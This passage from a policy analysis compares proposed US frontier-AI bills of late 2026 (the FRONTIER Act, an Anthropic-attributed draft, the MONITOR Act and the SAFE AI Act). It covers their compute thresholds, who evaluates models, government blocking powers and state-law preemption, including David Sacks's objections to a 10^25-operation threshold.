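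David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models are at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals.

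Public evidence only partly supports Sacks's figure of 10^27. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in September was half that size. The newest models may be larger, since companies rarely publish their totals. But McCandlish, who may not have been replying to Sacks, said that most of the 2026 models from Anthropic, a leading company, were below 10^26. That puts them at less than ten times the proposed threshold. A threshold close to 10^27 would have left nearly all of them out.

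Sacks is more convincing when he says "eventually". As computing gets cheaper, many start-ups will be able to afford runs of 10^25 operations. If 10^25 stayed in the statute with no company-size test and no review, the law would gradually cover companies that nobody intended it to cover. That is a reason to add a size test and a review, but it does not show that 10^25 is too low today. Anthropic has argued since June for applying 10^25 to large developers. Under such a rule, a start-up would be exempt until it became a large developer.

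AI safety advocates attacked the same draft for nearly the opposite reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. The draft required the court to weigh the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. The department could never set standards for evaluators or what counts as a safe model.

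Both criticisms can be right, since a bill can cover many companies and still do little about any of them. The combination even has some logic. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter duties should have higher thresholds, so a threshold of 10^25 suits weak powers better than strong ones. But outside evaluation costs money even when the evaluator cannot stop a release, and a small developer would notice that cost more than the rest of the bill.

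Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after the backlash, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The specific concession Hashim quotes concerns state laws, not the compute threshold. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough".

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

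By the first week of December, three more ambitious proposals had appeared. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had turned their outline of the SAFE AI Act into a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers these proposals would give the government, but not their definitions of which models would be covered. The table adds the two earlier texts, whose compute thresholds are public.

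| Proposal | Compute threshold | Who evaluates | How the government could stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | 10^26 | Licensed independent organisations | Temporary emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce | Overrides state rules on the same duties |
| Draft attributed to Anthropic, October | 10^25 | Evaluators who certify themselves | Order from a federal court | Overrides state frontier AI laws |
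| FRONTIER Act, revised | – | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones remain |
| MONITOR Act | – | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | Stronger ones remain |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | – | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of Commerce can block release; models must meet federal standards | Stronger ones remain |

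The July version of the FRONTIER Act creates an emergency power that applies only to frontier models. Using it requires a written finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by events such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Such a finding is direct evidence of danger and much better than a count of operations. Yet officials could not use the power if they made the same finding about a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, because it would fall below the bill's threshold. The threshold is defensible for deciding who must send in reports, but it is hard to defend as a limit on what the government may do once it has found the danger.

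The definition would matter even more under the MONITOR Act's licensing, because it would determine whether a model needs permission at all. The SAFE AI Act draft would use tests before internal as well as external deployment, which partly answers the objection that testing comes too late. It would also let CAISI require a company to limit the growth of its models' capabilities or the "inputs to the development of frontier models".

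Compute is one of those inputs, so under the draft it could be rationed as well as used to trigger a duty. Limiting a company's compute to hold back its models' abilities works only if compute predicts ability for that company, with its current data and methods. This is again the predictive reading, but it is more defensible here because CAISI could use the company's own scaling curves and revise the limit when its methods changed; neither is possible with a number fixed in a statute. The limit would still have to count post-training. Otherwise the company could respect a limit on pre-training and improve its models in other ways, as Kaplan warned about limits on loss.

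Hashim and colleagues regard the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three but note that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it. At the middle estimate of efficiency gains, each computing operation would by then achieve nearly five times as much as it did when the law passed.
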